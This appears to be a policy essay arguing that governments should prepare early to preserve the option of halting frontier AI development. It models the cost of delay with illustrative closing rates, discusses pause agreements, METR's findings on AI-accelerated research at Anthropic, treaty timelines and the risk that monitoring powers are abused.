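The five pathways that are almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Researchers can't unlearn an efficient training method, and nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers. The four reversible ones depend on political choices or on equipment that engineers can replace. A government that refuses inspectors this year might admit them after an election. The remaining six are in between. States could in principle recover chips from hidden sites, for instance, but the search would take a lot of money and political support.

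The pathways also cause or worsen one another, so a pathway that is reversible at first can have irreversible results. In Barnett's scheme, eight of the other fourteen could directly lead a developer to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and eight could make states refuse inspection or make that refusal harder to overcome. If AI companies persuaded a government to keep inspectors out, a secret project could train a dangerous model and a thief could publish it. The government could let inspectors in later, but that would not undo the model's release.

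The ratings are Barnett's judgement alone and have no probabilities attached, but they are still useful for setting priorities. A government with limited time should first prevent the permanent losses and the reversible problems that lead to them.

### Why use is harder to control than training

Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, governments have to control its use, which is much harder than controlling its training.

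Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If training takes 50,000 of them and running the model takes eight, that is enough for at most 440 training clusters or 2.75 million clusters that run the model. Inspectors might watch 440 large sites, which need conspicuous buildings and power lines, but they could not watch millions of small ones.

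A developer that deleted the model couldn't prove that no copies remained, so rivals would have to trust that it hadn't kept one. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also normally creates many copies, because developers spread a model across thousands of chips and save it repeatedly.

Restrictions on human researchers would achieve little if a model running on a small cluster could automate AI research. Barnett also thinks governments may find such a model harder to recognise as dangerous than one that could attack people directly.

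### Deciding before the danger is clear

Governments considering restraint face Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what to control. Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. He recommended policies that are easy to correct, because early decisions will often be wrong.

Economists use option value to analyse such choices. If a loss would be permanent and better information is coming, it can be worth making a sacrifice to keep a choice open. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that governments will eventually learn that frontier AI is too dangerous to continue. In that case, restraint would prevent 100 units of harm at a loss of 40.

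| Choice today | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Halt now, whether or not AI is dangerous | 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 |
| Do nothing and lose the ability to halt | 0 |
| Keep the ability to halt and use it only if AI proves dangerous | 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18, minus the cost of keeping it |

In this example, a halt today does more harm than good, but governments should still give up as much as 18 units to be able to halt later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar case. It supports an eventual halt, but its main recommendation for now is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". It argues that even people who doubt that AI could escape human control should support this, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

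Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. A government can't recover the money it spends on an unnecessary monitoring system, and it may be reluctant to give up powers it no longer needs.

### What a year's delay costs

To decide when to start, governments can compare the time a measure takes to build with the time until it stops being possible. Suppose the window closes at a constant rate h, building takes B years and work starts after a delay of d years. The probability of finishing in time is then

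exp(−h(B + d)).

Suppose the window for restraint closes at a rate of 0.3 a year, which means an open window has a 26 percent chance of closing within the next year. A measure that takes two years to build then has a 55 percent chance of being finished before the window closes if work starts now, and a 41 percent chance if work starts in a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate.

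Waiting a year therefore lowers the chance of success by 0.14. In the example above, where a working option is worth 18, that is a loss of about 2.6. Governments should compare this loss with what they would save by waiting. Suppose the measure costs 5 to build. If another year of research were certain to show whether AI is dangerous, governments would avoid that cost in the 70 percent of cases where it isn't, saving 3.5 on average, so they should wait. If the research had only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, the average saving would be 0.7, and they should start now.

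Preparation that cuts the building time from two years to one also raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.74. Barnett's recommendations are mostly preparation of this kind and would not stop AI development. Governments would locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop devices that can distinguish training from other uses, and require developers to report their models' capabilities. The United States and China would also exchange information about their data centres and AI progress.

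### A deadline nobody can see

Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a developer trains a model, what it will be able to do. Governments might therefore recognise a point of no return only after passing it. If they could count on a warning two years before restraint stopped being possible, they could wait for it and still act in time, but without that assurance, the sign they wait for may come too late.

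The cost of a year's delay depends on how the closing rate behaves. All these cases assume that building takes two years.

| Closing rate per year | Success if work starts now | Success if it starts in a year | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Either 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 now, growing by half each year | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
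| 0.3 now, doubling each year | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Delay does much more harm if the rate is rising. But uncertainty alone isn't always a reason to hurry. If the rate could be either 0.1 or 0.5, waiting does slightly less harm than if the rate is known to be 0.3. Waiting also does less harm if the window may have closed already, because starting at once might achieve nothing. Barnett's case for acting early therefore depends mainly on the lack of a warning and on the possibility that the rate is rising.

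At a rate of 1.0, a two-year project will probably fail whenever it starts. Governments would do better to choose a weaker measure that takes six months, which would have a 0.61 chance of being ready in time.

### A pause can run out too

The calculation so far assumes that a measure keeps working once it exists. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI can weaken even while both obey it. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed after a year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause while their AI stays the same.

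The leader then has less time to notice cheating and respond, so monitoring has to improve. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if they race or if it is caught cheating in time. Complying is the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. To meet that threshold, inspectors need to detect a violation in 31 months on average at the start of the pause, and in 15 months after two years.

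Better monitoring costs more, and in the example it costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A pause is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it could catch up within 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, so the agreement can start only if monitoring is cheaper.

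Gan also describes a case in which governments could start too early. If a race would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to resume research isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation in this case is sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

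These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because in the main example a follower that cheats still reaches the final level of capability after the leader. But the mechanism matters for the draft treaty, which would track new chips without stopping their production, so a long pause might also need a limit on how quickly each country adds chips.

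### Research that has already sped up

The most direct recent evidence on the pace of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

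Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the result may not hold for messier tasks, which are harder to grade. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning.

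By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. That cause is less worrying than AI doing its own research, because a new type of model could produce a burst of progress that later fades.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI progress might keep accelerating after its pace doubles. Capabilities depend on both compute and research, so research findings must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Findings depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Better models could then increase researchers' productivity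 again. If that feedback continues, the closing rate is more like the rising rates in the table than the constant ones.

Only some pathways would close faster. Algorithmic progress and dangerous models would arrive sooner, but the number of hidden chips depends more on factories and smugglers than on AI progress. If AI progress accounted for half of a closing rate of 0.3, doubling that half would raise the rate to 0.45. A two-year project starting now would succeed with probability 0.41, the same as if governments had waited a year to start it at the old rate.

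The assessment also shows how hard it is to recognize in time that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress or the company expects it to. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The evaluators had a written threshold and access to internal data, but they took almost four months to reach an answer, and it was still tentative.

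### How long laws and treaties take

Governments have taken from a few months to many years to put comparable measures in place. The last two columns show the probability that a measure taking equally long would be in place before the window closed.

| Measure | Time taken | Chance at a rate of 0.3 | Chance at a rate of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch limits on chip-making equipment, from the agreement with the US to licensing (2023) | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.67 |
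| Illinois' AI safety law, from signature to its main duties (2026–28) | 18 months | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models (2021–26) | 5 years 4 months | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| START nuclear arms treaty, from first talks to signature (1982–91) | 9 years | 0.07 | Less than 0.01 |

START is the closest precedent for an AI treaty with intrusive inspections, because the two sides deeply distrusted each other. Its negotiations took nine years. Scher and colleagues describe them as intermittent, so continuous work might have been faster, but the nine years don't include the time it took to bring the treaty into force.

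The Netherlands imposed its limits quickly because it used an existing system of export licences. Legislators could prepare for AI in the same way, by giving an agency the power to inspect large data centres or pause training runs under defined conditions. The slow debate over that power would then happen before anyone needed to use it. But preparation can also be slow. The US Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips, was still a bill 19 months after its introduction.

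### Rules aimed at the wrong target

A government that acts early may regulate the wrong thing. The EU chose a training-compute threshold in 2023, before reasoning models made run-time compute much more important. Scher and colleagues answer that a technical body could revise the treaty's thresholds, and that members would review the whole agreement every three years. But the United States or China could veto a revision. If algorithmic progress required lowering the threshold every year, a single veto could leave it too high.

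The objection is weaker against preparation. A register of chips and a staff of trained inspectors would be useful under many rules, including a higher threshold or a simple duty to report. But they would be of little use if a new kind of AI needed far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty itself would then be much harder to enforce. Governments should therefore fund people who can test models as well as hardware tracking.

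### If progress is slower than feared

METR's estimate covers one company and, on some analyses, is compatible with a speed-up of only 10 percent. A sceptic might put the closing rate at 0.1, which would make the loss from a year's delay 0.08. Waiting would then make sense if another year were likely to produce a much better design.

Slower AI progress wouldn't by itself preserve the option of restraint, because chips would continue to spread and businesses would continue to rely on AI. Forecasters can also underestimate the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. One forecast that proved too low doesn't show that the next will be, but it is a reason not to plan only for slow progress. Cheap preparation makes sense whether progress is slow or fast,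 while the case for expensive or restrictive measures depends much more on the pace.

### Crises and second chances

A crisis can make governments accept rules they had rejected, as Wilkinson and colleagues argue in their Chatham House paper. This is a good objection to assuming that every lost opportunity for restraint is lost permanently. Three of Barnett's four reversible pathways are political, and a serious accident might weaken AI companies' influence, persuade states to admit inspectors and make threats of punishment credible.

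It would do nothing about the pathways that are almost impossible to reverse. If the crisis began with a published model, governments would become willing to act only after they could no longer contain it. The July attack on Hugging Face, a milder warning, has so far led to proposals and voluntary delays but no binding limit on the pace of development.

The prospect of a crisis is therefore another reason to prepare. Suppose the window is still open when a crisis occurs and continues to close at a rate of 0.3 a year. If governments then need two years to build a monitoring system, they have a 0.55 chance of finishing before the window closes. If they already have a draft agreement and trained inspectors, they might need only six months, which would raise the chance to 0.86.

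### Monitoring powers and their abuse

The draft treaty would create powers that a government could easily misuse. Officials would know the location of every group of AI chips larger than 16 H100s, including those owned by many university laboratories and small companies. They would also interview researchers about their work and decide which methods researchers could study. The treaty would have no end date.

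Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain unmatched power. They propose narrow legal authority, shared international control and public reporting as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live with the monitoring for decades before it prevented anything. Shared control would also offer little protection to a Chinese or American researcher whose own government abused the information.

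A government needs much less power to preserve the option of restraint than to use it. It could register large data centres and require reports from frontier developers without interviewing academics or approving their research. It could also make the powers expire unless legislators renewed them, and let courts review each inspection.

Delay could also make eventual monitoring more intrusive, because algorithmic progress may let small users, whom inspectors can leave alone today, train dangerous models.
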